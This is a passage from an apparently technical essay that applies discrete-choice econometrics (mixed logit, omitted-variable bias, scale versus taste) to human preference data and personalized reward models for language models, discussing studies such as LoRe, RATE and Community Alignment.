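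A developer could also fairly argue that none of this matters for predicting choices if the mix of people, prompts and responses stays the same. Experts would go on asking expert questions and getting answers they like. The argument is weaker for a pooled reward model, which gives an answer the same score regardless of who asked for it, and weaker still once training pushes the language model toward responses the annotators never saw.

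The remedy is to assign at least some of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues did this in Community Alignment, where 2,582 prompts each have judgments from at least ten annotators. Annotators also wrote their own prompts so that the data would cover real uses. Random assignment of prompts carries over to annotation more easily than any other tool of experimental design, because it doesn't require anyone to list the features of a text. But an annotator who didn't write the prompt has to guess what the writer wanted, and may care less about the answer.

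### Near-duplicate responses

A researcher who builds choice sets also decides how often each kind of option appears. When a language model generates the options, some kinds may appear many times with trivial changes in wording. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with the standard way of fitting a reward model, adding a near-copy of an existing response can substantially change the fitted scores, even with unlimited data on every pair.

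The reason is that when people disagree, a single fitted logit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others in the data. Suppose annotators compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Romance beats art in 60% of comparisons and food in 55%, while art beats food in 70%. Romance has an average win rate of 57.5% and art 55%, so romance ranks first. Adding a second, almost identical food description changes romance's average to $(60+55+55)/3 = 56.7\%$ and art's to $(40+70+70)/3 = 60\%$. Art now ranks first, although most annotators still prefer romance to art.

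The result depends on what else is in the dataset because the data pool people with different tastes. If everyone shared one set of utilities and the logit were correct, the first and third percentages would imply that romance beats food 78% of the time, and with enough data the duplicates would do no harm.

Procaccia and colleagues tried a similar case with generated descriptions of Paris and a language model standing in for three types of annotator. The reward model scored romance highest with the original responses and art highest after they added near-copies. Their proposed correction weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its near-copy then split a weight between them, so adding near-copies barely changes the scores. They say the case is an illustration and doesn't show how common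 near-copies are. The narrow range of answers that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that near-copies are common, though responses can express the same values without being near-copies. Reweighting also can't make up for responses that no model generated, because it only adjusts the weights of responses already in the data.

### Editing one feature at a time

Developers might now be able to use language models to create controlled choice sets. They can ask a model to make a response more formal, or less confident, without changing anything else, and then have annotators compare the versions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data in roughly this way. Where the rewriting works, it removes the correlations among features in the original sample. The prompts would still depend on which annotator wrote them, so developers would also have to assign prompts.

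It is hard to change one attribute of a response without changing others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used rewrites to find out which attributes reward models respond to. They observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too when told to reverse a text's sentiment. To check for such side effects, they rewrote responses twice, reversing the sentiment and then restoring it, and scored them with a reward model. The scores would have returned to their original distribution if the rewriter had changed only sentiment, but they did not.

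Their correction is to compare two texts that have both been through the rewriter. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, let $y^-$ be a rewrite without it and $y^{-+}$ a rewrite of $y^-$ with the attribute restored. The estimated effect on the reward $R$ is the average of

$$R(y^{-+}) - R(y^{-})$$

instead of $R(y) - R(y^{-})$. Both texts now have their typos fixed, so the fixing cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of everything else. They applied the method to reward models and not to people, but nothing prevents a developer from showing annotators the same two rewritten texts.

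The assumption about direction is plausible for typos but doubtful for many features that developers care about. A model asked to make a response more helpful will tend to add material, and one asked to make it less helpful will tend to cut. The change in length depends on the direction of the edit, so it doesn't cancel out. One could count length as part of helpfulness, but then the experiment would measure the two together, which the edit was supposed to avoid. Reber and colleagues recognize that the wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute. Asking for a more helpful response is a different treatment from asking for a more helpful response with additional information. In the electricity survey, by contrast, 7 cents had the same meaning whatever else the offer said.

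An edit can also fail by changing too little. In one of their examples, a reviewer claims to have kindly given a film a 2 instead of a 1 because it was the worst movie. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating, so the review now contradicts itself. An annotator who rejected it might be objecting to the contradiction rather than the praise. Choice experiments can also produce unrealistic combinations of attribute levels, but their designers can go through the list of attributes and rule those combinations out in advance.

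Even with a perfect edit, the developer learns its effect only for the prompts tested. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing. Shortening a response could therefore help in one case and hurt in the other, and the average effect would depend on the mix of tasks.

A cruder form of control is to hold a feature constant across all responses. Kirk and colleagues told all 21 models in PRISM to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't affect the ratings. Longer responses still got higher scores. To the extent that such a limit works, the data can't show how people would value answers longer than that.

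Editing isolates some features much better than others. A rewriter can turn a bulleted list into paragraphs and keep nearly every word, so the comparison is almost as controlled as one between two electricity offers that differ only in contract length. To make a response less truthful, the rewriter has to change a particular claim, and the effect on annotators will depend on which claim it changes and whether they notice.

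## Taste differences and unmeasured attributes

A developer can count the words in a response but usually can't measure whether it is correct. If annotators care about correctness and the fitted model includes only length, the length coefficient will absorb part of the effect of correctness whenever the two are correlated. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. Textbooks mostly discuss how it distorts the average coefficient, but it can also make people with the same tastes appear to have different ones.

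Revelt and Train found an implausibly wide spread in tastes for the time-of-day rate, presumably because of the shape of the distribution they assumed. An estimated spread may therefore partly reflect the model's assumptions rather than real differences between people.

### Attributes left out of a choice experiment

The electricity offers didn't state how often the power would fail. A customer who reads about an unknown company charging 7 cents may conclude that its service is poor. Varying price independently of the other listed attributes doesn't prevent this, because the customer infers the link between price and service. If some customers draw this conclusion and others don't, they will respond differently to the same price even if they have the same tastes for money and good service. The average premium for the local utility may also include guesses about reliability. A researcher can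 state the missing attribute in every offer, or tell respondents that the suppliers are alike in all other ways, though respondents may not believe it.

In market data, prices reflect differences in quality that buyers and sellers can see but the researcher may not have recorded. Of two cars with the same size and engine, the better-made one costs more. A researcher who records size, engine and price but not workmanship will underestimate how much buyers dislike high prices, because the estimated price coefficient will be too close to zero, or even positive.

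One remedy is an alternative-specific constant, a separate term $\alpha_j$ in the utility of each product. It absorbs everything about the product that is the same for all buyers. Researchers can then estimate the effect of price only from changes in the price of a single product, so the product must appear many times at different prices, and its unrecorded quality must not change with its price.

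Where that isn't possible, economists look for an instrument, a variable that affects the price but has no other connection with what buyers want, such as a tariff on some imported cars. One way to use it is a control function, in which the researcher predicts each price from the instrument and the recorded attributes, then adds the prediction error to the utility as an extra term. The error tends to be high when something unrecorded, such as good workmanship, has raised the price, so it stands in for workmanship. The price coefficient then reflects only the remaining variation in price. This method depends on the instrument affecting choices only through the price, which the data usually can't confirm.

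A model can also give each person a separate constant for each alternative, to represent, for example, one traveler's general liking for trains. Estimates of these constants are unreliable when each person makes only a few choices, so Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, propose predicting a person's constants and coefficients from demographic and economic characteristics.

None of these remedies fits preference annotation well. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so a constant for each response would fit every choice perfectly, and the effect of length could not be estimated. A constant for each prompt cancels out because both responses answer the same prompt. A personal constant needs an alternative that stays the same from one choice to the next, like the train, but "the response on the left" keeps only its position on the screen. A developer could give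 each language model that wrote responses its own constant, but responses from the same model would still vary in correctness.

Instruments have the same problem as rewriting. A developer could tell the language model to be brief on a random half of the prompts, which would certainly change the length of the answers. But brief answers also leave out things that annotators may care about.

### How identical people come to look different

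Take a pair of responses, and let $x$ be the difference in length between them and $w$ the difference in correctness, each scaled to have variance one. Suppose that everyone has the same utility difference,

$$U = \beta x + \gamma w + \varepsilon ,$$

with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The analyst observes $x$ but not $w$. People write their own prompts, and the relation between length and correctness depends on what they ask. For the pairs that person $n$ sees, write

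$$w = \rho_n x + e ,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rate at which correctness rises with length and $e$ is the part of correctness unrelated to length. Substituting this into the utility gives

$$U = (\beta + \gamma\rho_n)\,x + (\gamma e + \varepsilon).$$

The coefficient on length now differs from person to person, although $\beta$ and $\gamma$ do not. An analyst who fits a separate coefficient for each person, or a mixed logit for the whole group, will find a spread of tastes for length that comes entirely from $\rho_n$.

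Suppose that no annotator cares about length ($\beta = 0$) and every annotator cares about correctness ($\gamma = 1$). For technical prompts, longer answers tend to be more correct because they include the steps and the exceptions, and $\rho = 0.8$. For casual prompts, longer answers tend to digress and contain errors, and $\rho = -0.4$. An annotator who writes only technical prompts gets a length coefficient of about 0.8 and seems to love long answers, while one who writes only casual prompts gets about $-0.4$ and seems to dislike them. If half the annotators are of each kind, the analyst reports an average taste for length of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, although the true mean and standard deviation are both zero.

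These values are exact for a linear regression and approximate for a logit. The leftover term $\gamma e$ adds noise, which pulls logit coefficients toward zero. With normally distributed differences, the two groups' coefficients would be closer to 0.75 and $-0.35$. The apparent disagreement is still large. When one response is one standard deviation longer than the other, the technical writers pick the longer one about 68% of the time and the casual writers about 41%.

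More data from each person makes the false coefficients more precise but doesn't correct them. Testing on held-out choices from the same people won't reveal the error if they keep writing the same kind of prompt, because someone who writes technical prompts will probably favor the longer answer next time too. The error would also remain if the analyst predicted each person's coefficient from demographic characteristics. For example, if younger annotators write more of the technical prompts, the analyst will conclude that younger people like long answers.

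The same algebra applies to the electricity customer who infers poor service from a low price. Here $\rho_n$ is the customer's belief about how service varies with price. The differences in $\rho_n$ between people are real, but they are differences in belief, and information about the company's service record could remove them without changing anyone's tastes.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that leaving out any feature that affects choices necessarily biases the estimates for the others, and they think a complete list of such features is implausible for text. "Necessarily" is too strong, since an omitted feature unrelated to the included ones mainly adds noise, but unrelated features are rare in generated text. Their own examples include formal tone, which tends to come with professional topics, and completeness, which seldom comes with brevity.

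A neural reward model takes the whole response as input, but it may still be unable to represent whether the response is correct. Length is easy to extract from text, while checking a claim about drug interactions requires medical knowledge that the network may not encode. If the network can't represent correctness, correctness is an omitted attribute, just as it is for an analyst who measures only word count. As reward models get better at judging correctness, some of the apparent variation in annotators' taste for length should disappear, even if their tastes stay the same.

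If all annotators judged the same pairs, they would all face the same $\rho$, so the false spread would vanish, although the average coefficient would still be wrong. Several judgments of one pair also let the analyst fit a constant for that pair, which absorbs everything about the two responses that matters equally to everyone.

Even when $\rho_n$ differs, two experiments can separate the explanations. Suppose the technical writers have a coefficient of 0.8 on their own prompts and the casual writers have $-0.4$ on theirs. The table gives the coefficient each explanation predicts for the technical writers in new conditions.

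| Explanation | Technical writers judge casual prompts | Technical writers judge technical pairs where length and correctness are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants only correctness | −0.4 | 0 |
| Technical writers like length and casual writers dislike it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Everyone wants long answers to technical prompts and short ones to casual prompts | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The developer can run the first experiment just by assigning prompts, and its results are enough to show whether people differ in their taste for length. The second experiment requires a way to measure or edit correctness.

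### Learned features have no fixed axes

The discussion so far has assumed that the feature labeled length measures length. Published methods for personalizing reward models illustrate a further problem that arises when a network learns its own features.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from a pretrained reward model, which turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers. They learn a matrix that reduces these to a few basis scores, shared by all users, and give each user a set of weights on the scores. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. For a new user they keep the matrix and fit only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than fitting a whole reward model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences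 with Reward Features*, arrived at almost the same design, without the restriction on the weights. In all three, person $n$'s reward is

$$r_n = \beta_n \cdot \varphi(\text{prompt}, \text{response}),$$

which looks just like the utility in a mixed logit with $\varphi$ in place of the listed attributes.

Barreto and colleagues say that each dimension of $\varphi$ can be interpreted as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much a person values it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) likewise describes each basis function as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. The mathematics doesn't support this. For any invertible matrix $A$,

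$$\beta_n \cdot \varphi = (A^{-\top}\beta_n)\cdot(A\varphi),$$

so a model with features $A\varphi$ and weights $A^{-\top}\beta_n$ gives every response the same reward for every person.

A two-person example shows how much this can change. Let Ann's reward be $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ and Bob's $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2$. Their weights are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so they agree about the first feature and disagree about the second. Another training run might instead learn the features $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ and $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2$. Ann's weights are then $(1, 0)$ and Bob's are $(0, 1)$, so they look like two types of person who care about entirely different things. The variance of the weight on the first feature is zero in the first description and a quarter in the second. Both descriptions assign the same rewards, so Ann's and Bob's choices cannot distinguish between them.

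Econometricians encounter a mild form of this whenever they change units. Measuring a price in dollars instead of cents multiplies the variance of its coefficient by 10,000. This causes no confusion because the researcher chose the attribute and its unit before fitting the model, and readers understand the unit. The finding that most electricity customers dislike long contracts is interpretable because "contract length" is defined outside the model.

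Some quantities stay the same when the features change. Let $d$ be the difference in features between two responses and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the weights over people. The variance of people's reward differences for that pair is $d^{\top}\Sigma d$. When the matrix $A$ transforms the features, $d$ becomes $Ad$ and $\Sigma$ becomes $A^{-\top}\Sigma A^{-1}$, so the variance is unchanged. An analyst can therefore say how much people disagree about these two responses, but not how much they disagree about an individual feature.

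Shenfeld and colleagues note this lack of uniqueness, but treat it mainly as a cause of unstable training and add a penalty on large user weights to control it. The penalty can't pick out one set of axes, because rotating all the weight vectors together leaves their lengths unchanged. LoRe's rule that weights must be non-negative and sum to one is more restrictive, but in general it still allows more than one set of basis functions. In Ann and Bob's case, the two basis functions could be Ann's reward and Bob's reward, with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. They could also be two more extreme rewards, $1.5$ times Ann's minus half of Bob's and $1.5$ times Bob's minus half of Ann's. Ann's weights would then be $(0.75, 0.25)$ and Bob's $(0.25, 0.75)$, and both would seem to have mixed tastes.

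Naming the features afterward can work when the true traits are known. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated users who each had two traits from a list, such as liking formal or concise answers. GPT-4 then labeled each principal component of the learned features after reading the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to some of the simulated traits. Principal components give a unique set of axes, apart from ties, but the axes depend on which users and responses are in the data. For real users, there is also no list of traits to check the labels against.

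Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 computed properties of a response, including its length and its number of adverbs. Their model predicted well with 32 learned features and with 128, so good prediction didn't require the features to match the 13 criteria one for one.

### Fixing the features first

To get meaningful weights, an analyst has to settle the features before fitting people's tastes to them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) does this, as econometricians do, and models judgments about who should receive humanitarian aid using eight vectors of taste over seven listed ethical criteria. Nowak generated 5.6 million synthetic sessions from a population with known tastes, and the model recovered the ranking of the criteria exactly and the hidden groups approximately. It has not yet been trained on real data, where, as Nowak says, there are no known tastes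 to check the results against. But the criteria have definitions, so it is at least clear what each weight refers to.

For text, the nearest equivalent is a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to list the differences between responses. Sparsity helps determine the axes, because most invertible matrices would mix the features and leave nearly all of them active at once. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) train one on 50 million passages of web text, freeze its encoder, and fit a reward that is a weighted sum of its features. They fit one set of weights for everybody, but each person could have their own. They also keep training the language-model layers that feed the frozen encoder, so the features aren't quite fixed in advance.

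*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that features learned separately from the reward may have little to do with what people prefer. This is the first problem again. If the fixed features leave out a quality that people care about, that quality becomes an omitted attribute, and its effect will appear in the weights of any features correlated with it.

Attribute names also need care, because two measures with the same name can differ. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a reward model's numerical representation that correspond to concepts such as confidence or formatting. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed only in that concept, and the average difference between their representations gave the direction. They repeated this for six concepts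 with a second language model and identical instructions. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.67 across the six concepts and was −0.25 for repetition, so moving toward "more repetitive" along one model's direction meant moving slightly toward "less repetitive" along the other's. Sampling error doesn't explain these differences, since directions computed from two halves of one model's examples had a cosine of about 0.95.

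### Prompts that identify their writers

A pooled reward model has no input for who is asking, but it does read the prompt. If the prompt reveals the writer, the network can compute

$$r(\text{prompt}, \text{response}) = \beta_{n(\text{prompt})} \cdot \varphi(\text{response}),$$

where $n(\text{prompt})$ is the person, or kind of person, who writes such prompts. Suppose that programmers really do like terse answers and novelists really do like expansive ones. A pooled network can learn to reward terse answers to questions about code and expansive ones to questions about plots. It will fit the data as well as a personalized model would, and adding personal weights will improve nothing. An analyst might conclude that programmers and novelists have the same tastes.

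The network has learned a difference between people as if it were a difference between prompts, so a novelist who asks about code gets the terse answer that programmers prefer, just as the worried patient got the jargon that medical experts prefer. This error can't arise when a mixed logit is fitted to a designed experiment, because the questions a respondent receives don't depend on who the respondent is.

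How much this happens depends on how much prompts reveal about the people who write them. In PRISM, most groups of very similar prompts had demographically mixed authors, so a network could not have stored much demographic variation this way. Expertise might be easier to infer from a prompt.

When prompts carry no information about the rater, pooling has a different effect. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on simulated raters whose tastes were unrelated to the prompts, then refitted only its last layer to each new rater. This did no better than leaving the model unadjusted. The features it had learned without knowing who was rating evidently didn't capture how the raters differed. Training on pooled data does little to make a network represent a property on which raters are evenly split. Whether a network learns features that describe how people differ can therefore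 depend on whether its training data distinguished them.

### What personalized models have found

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices in PRISM from about four examples per person, against 62.5% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues later found a bug in the released code, which stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. Every basis function converged on the direction that detected this formatting. When both responses were formatted alike, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the starting reward model. Eldagla and colleagues add that they traced the discrepancy in the published figures to this bug through private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. The bug is an extreme example of how a learned feature can predict choices almost perfectly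 without reflecting anyone's tastes.

They also built a model that separates shared tastes from personal ones. Each user's weights are the sum of a population part and a personal deviation, $w_n = \bar w + \delta_n$. The weights may be negative, so the same basis function can raise the reward for one user and lower it for another. Because of the indeterminacy, they interpret only the rewards that the weights produce, not individual basis functions.

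For 200 Community Alignment users, who had typically made about 225 choices each, the full model predicted 67% of held-out choices, 3 percentage points more than the pretrained reward model. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed this accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The personal terms did not improve accuracy for users with at least 250 choices either. For 60 new users, the population weights alone predicted 66.6% of choices, while adjusting them to five of each user's own choices lowered accuracy to 65.4%. In both Community Alignment and PRISM, the reward fitted to a user predicted that user's choices about as well as the reward fitted to another user chosen at random.

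The method can detect taste differences when they exist. With 60 simulated users whose tastes were known and conflicting, a user's own reward outperformed another user's by 40 percentage points. In a second check, Eldagla and colleagues kept PRISM's real responses but planted opposite tastes in two groups of users. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 choices per user.

This evidence counts against large taste differences of the kind the model can express, whether true or false. If prompt-writing habits had given these users very different values of $\beta + \gamma\rho_n$, the personal terms would have improved held-out prediction, because a false coefficient predicts as well as a true one while the habits last. Either the habits differ less than in the example of technical and casual writers, or the network represents nearly everything important about the responses.

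People may still want different things. The people surveyed for Community Alignment disagreed widely within every country when they saw responses chosen to differ in values. Eldagla and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out preferences that are weaker or encoded differently. Their representation came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a model may neglect features on which people are evenly split. The planted tastes can't reveal this neglect, because they lay along directions already in the representation. Where annotators wrote their own prompts, the population part may also have absorbed some personal taste through those prompts.

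The evidence for real differences in taste is stronger when someone other than the annotators wrote the source text. Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on 40 paid workers' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. With 100 examples per worker, they reported 65.6% for LoRe and 60.0% for a pooled model. With 150, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%. The workers didn't write the posts, so their writing habits couldn't have produced the gap. But Eldagla and colleagues didn't retest this dataset, and it isn't clear whether the bug affected it.

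Shenfeld and colleagues considered PRISM unusable for their method as it stood, because its users had not judged the same prompts. They had language models imitate the users and supply 50 judgments per prompt, so their large gains on PRISM were measured on simulated people. They also ran a small study with 28 volunteers, who each judged pairs from a common set of prompts. After learning from 15 choices, the method's responses beat GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But the volunteers never saw responses tailored to a different volunteer. If most of them wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o tends to give, one adjustment for everybody could have done as well.

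### What prediction requires

A developer who wants only to predict choices can fairly call the indeterminacy harmless, because the matrix $A$ cancels out of every reward and so can't affect which of two responses the model predicts a person will choose. Perhaps the main reason Barreto and colleagues give for a linear design is that a developer can pass a new user's weights to existing methods for steering a language model. Those methods need only the weights and the features together, so nobody has to know what any individual feature means.

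An omitted attribute is a bigger problem, because predictions made without it may fail when circumstances change. A coefficient of 0.8 on length predicts the technical writer's choices well on their usual prompts, but not when they ask for a birthday message. The developer can often deal with this, still without working out what anyone truly values, by letting the reward depend on the prompt as well as the person and by checking predictions on prompts that the person wouldn't normally write.

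A fitted reward can predict choices reliably without reliably describing the preferences behind them, as Eldagla and colleagues' results show. They split 941 users of Community Alignment into two halves and fitted a population reward to each. The two rewards gave very similar scores to held-out responses, with a correlation of 0.92, and one half's reward predicted the other half's choices with accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the other half's own reward. But the cosine between the two rewards' directions was only 0.37. The directions could differ this much because the 4,096 underlying numbers are so strongly correlated across real responses that quite different weightings of them give nearly the same scores. The matrix $A$ does not explain the difference, since those numbers were the same for both halves.

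The reply fails when a developer reads or edits the weights directly. A company might sort users into segments by their weights, tell its designers that customers disagree most about feature 3, or delete a feature because everyone weights it equally. With Ann and Bob, the first feature would look shared after one training run and like something only Ann cares about after another.

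## Noise and disagreement among annotators

Suppose two annotators each judge many pairs in which response A differs from response B in the same way. The first picks A 62% of the time and the second 88%. In log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, these rates are about 0.5 and 2, so a logit model fitted to each annotator's choices estimates a utility difference four times as large for the second. The choices fit two explanations equally well. The second annotator may care four times as much about whatever makes A better, or the two may care equally while haste, misreading and unmodeled qualities affect the first annotator's choices four times as much.

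A developer combining the judgments needs to know whether an annotator who chooses more consistently cares more or is just more careful. Suppose one annotator picks A 88% of the time and two others pick B 62% of the time. If the log-odds measure how much each person cares, the utility differences are 2, −0.5 and −0.5, and A has the higher total. If all three care equally and the first is just more careful, the differences are 1, −1 and −1, and B has the higher total. A wins about 55% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model trained on them scores A higher. That ranking is correct only if the log-odds measure how much each person cares.

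### Why choices reveal only a product

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, write person $n$'s utility for an option as

$$U_n = \alpha_n x + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_n},$$

where $\alpha_n$ holds the person's tastes, $\varepsilon$ is standard Gumbel noise and $\sigma_n$ is the person's scale (the subscript distinguishes it from the logistic function $\sigma$). A larger $\sigma_n$ means less noise. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which option has the highest, so the person makes the same choices with utility

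$$\sigma_n U_n = (\sigma_n\alpha_n)\,x + \varepsilon .$$

Taste and scale now appear only as the product $\sigma_n\alpha_n$, so even unlimited choices can identify only this product. In the opening example, where $x$ differs by 1, the products are 0.5 and 2. They could come from tastes of 0.5 and 2 with both scales equal to 1, or from scales of 0.5 and 2 with both tastes equal to 1.

When answers vary on several attributes, choices give more evidence about whether annotators differ in their preferences or only in scale, because scale multiplies all of a person's coefficients by the same number. Suppose one annotator has coefficients of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 on brevity, and another has 2 and 1. Both value accuracy twice as much as brevity, so scale alone could account for the difference. It couldn't if the second annotator had 2 and 0.25, and so valued accuracy eight times as much as brevity,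 because scale doesn't change the ratio between coefficients. Hess (2026) notes in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that a pure scale effect likewise cancels when a researcher divides an attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient. Scale is also positive, so it can't reverse a preference. An annotator with a coefficient of −1 on brevity wants longer answers, however carefully they choose.

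Within the model, choices can show that two people's tastes differ but not that their scales differ, because any set of coefficients is consistent with everyone having a scale of 1.

### The dispute over separating scale from taste

In the years around 2000, Jordan Louviere and others began to argue that much of what mixed logits reported as differences in taste was really differences in scale. In 2010 Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and Wasi put forward a model meant to tell the two apart, the generalized multinomial logit. In Hess and Train's notation, person $n$'s coefficient on attribute $l$ is

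$$\beta_{nl} = \sigma_n a_l + \big(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\sigma_n\big)\,\tilde\alpha_{nl},$$

where $a_l$ is the average taste and $\tilde\alpha_{nl}$ is the person's deviation from it. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how far scale stretches the deviations as well as the average. Many applications set it to zero, which leaves $\beta_{nl} = \sigma_n(a_l + \tilde\alpha_{nl})$. Researchers usually take $\sigma_n$ to be lognormal and the deviations to be independent normal variables, and they read the estimated spread of $\sigma_n$ as the amount by which scale varies in the population.

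Hess and Rose argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the two can't be separated, and Hess and Train later extended the argument.

1. Choice probabilities depend on scale and taste only through their product, $\beta_n$.
2. The choices of many people can therefore reveal at most how $\beta_n$ varies over the population.
3. Variation in scale makes all of a person's coefficients larger or smaller together, so it appears in the data as correlation between coefficients.
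4. Tastes can be correlated for other reasons. Households that respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient appliance, for example, also tend to respond strongly to a cheap loan for it.
5. A mixed logit with unrestricted correlations already allows for all these causes at once. The generalized multinomial logit, as researchers normally use it, has a single parameter for correlation, and that parameter picks up whatever correlation exists, from any cause.

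A large, statistically significant spread in $\sigma_n$ is therefore not evidence that scale varies. A better fit is not evidence of this either, because multiplying two random terms gives $\beta_n$ a more flexible distribution, which may match the data better for reasons unrelated to scale.

Hess and Rose illustrated this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 travelers made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. They fitted models with and without a separate lognormal scale, under several assumptions about tastes. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, where a less negative value means a better fit.

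| Assumed distribution of tastes | No separate scale | Separate scale |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 |
| Correlated normal | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Independent lognormal | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
| Correlated lognormal | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

With normal tastes, one extra parameter for scale improves the log-likelihood by about 300. That gain alone doesn't show that scale varies, because a lognormal variable times a normal one is not normal, so the extra parameter also changes the shape of the distribution. In the last row, tastes are lognormal and stay lognormal when multiplied by a lognormal scale, so the shape can't change. The improvement there almost disappears, and Hess and Rose attribute the rest to simulation error.

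In the model with independent lognormal tastes, the logarithm of scale had an estimated standard deviation of 1.86, more than 18 times its standard error. When tastes could be correlated, the estimate fell to 0.12 and was indistinguishable from zero. The two models fit almost equally well, so a researcher could have reported either large differences in scale or none from the same choices.

According to Hess and Rose, Fiebig and colleagues conceded that one could also read their model as a more flexible distribution of tastes. Hess and Rose hold that this is the only correct reading, and the algebra supports them. A researcher can legitimately test whether the one-parameter pattern of correlation is adequate. Keane and Wasi compared such restrictions on ten datasets in 2013 and found that the best-fitting one varied by dataset. Even where the one-parameter pattern passes the test, the result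 is compatible with differences in scale but doesn't establish them.

Information from outside the choices can help. Hess and Rose mention measured characteristics of the person or the task, a second kind of measurement that also depends on scale, and utility functions that are not linear in the coefficients. They warn that each of these can reflect something other than scale. In November 2026 Hess was still correcting papers that call the price coefficient "the scale parameter", although people may be more sensitive to price simply because they have less money.

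The result carries over fully to annotation because the argument does not depend on where $x$ came from, but the meaning of the noise changes.

### Noise relative to a network

Scale measures how strongly the factors included in a model influence choices, relative to the factors left out. In the electricity survey, the included factors are listed explicitly. A reward model includes whatever factors its network has learned to represent, so the same annotator can appear noisy under one reward model and consistent under another.

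Suppose two annotators are equally careful, but the first has a coefficient of 1 on clarity and 3 on accuracy, and the second has 3 on clarity and 1 on accuracy. Suppose also that the differences in clarity and accuracy between responses are unrelated and normally distributed with variance one. A network that represents clarity but not accuracy treats accuracy as noise, so it gives the first annotator a coefficient of about 0.5 and the second about 2.6. The second then appears about five times as reliable. A network that represents only accuracy produces the same two figures with the annotators swapped. If a network represents both, neither annotator appears noisier than the other.

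A developer who scores annotators' reliability with one reward model therefore can't safely use those scores to filter training data for a better one. The annotators who looked erratic may have been responding to qualities that the first model didn't capture, in which case the new model has the most to learn from their choices.

Pooling annotators leaves even more out of the model. If the model assumes one reward for everybody, it includes only the difference in reward between responses, and anything else an annotator cares about counts as noise. Most methods for estimating reliability start by assuming a single shared reward.

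### Reliability as agreement with a shared reward

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the rewards of items and the competence of crowdworkers together, without needing any questions whose right answers are known. Worker $s$ picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(c_s\,(r_i - r_j)\big),$$

where the competence $c_s$ lies between −1 and 1. A worker with $c_s = 1$ follows the rewards as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model says, one with $c_s = 0$ guesses, and one with a negative value tends to pick the worse item. The algorithm estimates competences with the rewards held fixed, then rewards with the competences held fixed, and repeats.

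This is the product of taste and scale again. Shejole and colleagues recognize that doubling every reward and halving every competence leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so they hold the average size of the rewards constant. That does not fix the sign, since reversing the sign of every reward and every competence also gives the same probabilities. A further assumption, such as that most workers are competent, has to settle which end of the scale is good. Competence can be separated from taste because all workers are assumed to respond to the same rewards. Under that assumption, a worker whose choices line up poorly with everyone else's must be noisy.

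Shejole and colleagues tested the method on questions for which the assumption is reasonable. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older. The method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. In a dataset on the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%. The method's advantage grew as they added simulated spammers and saboteurs, who made up as much as 44% of the workforce. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, enough to estimate a separate reward for it, whereas most chatbot responses appear in only one.

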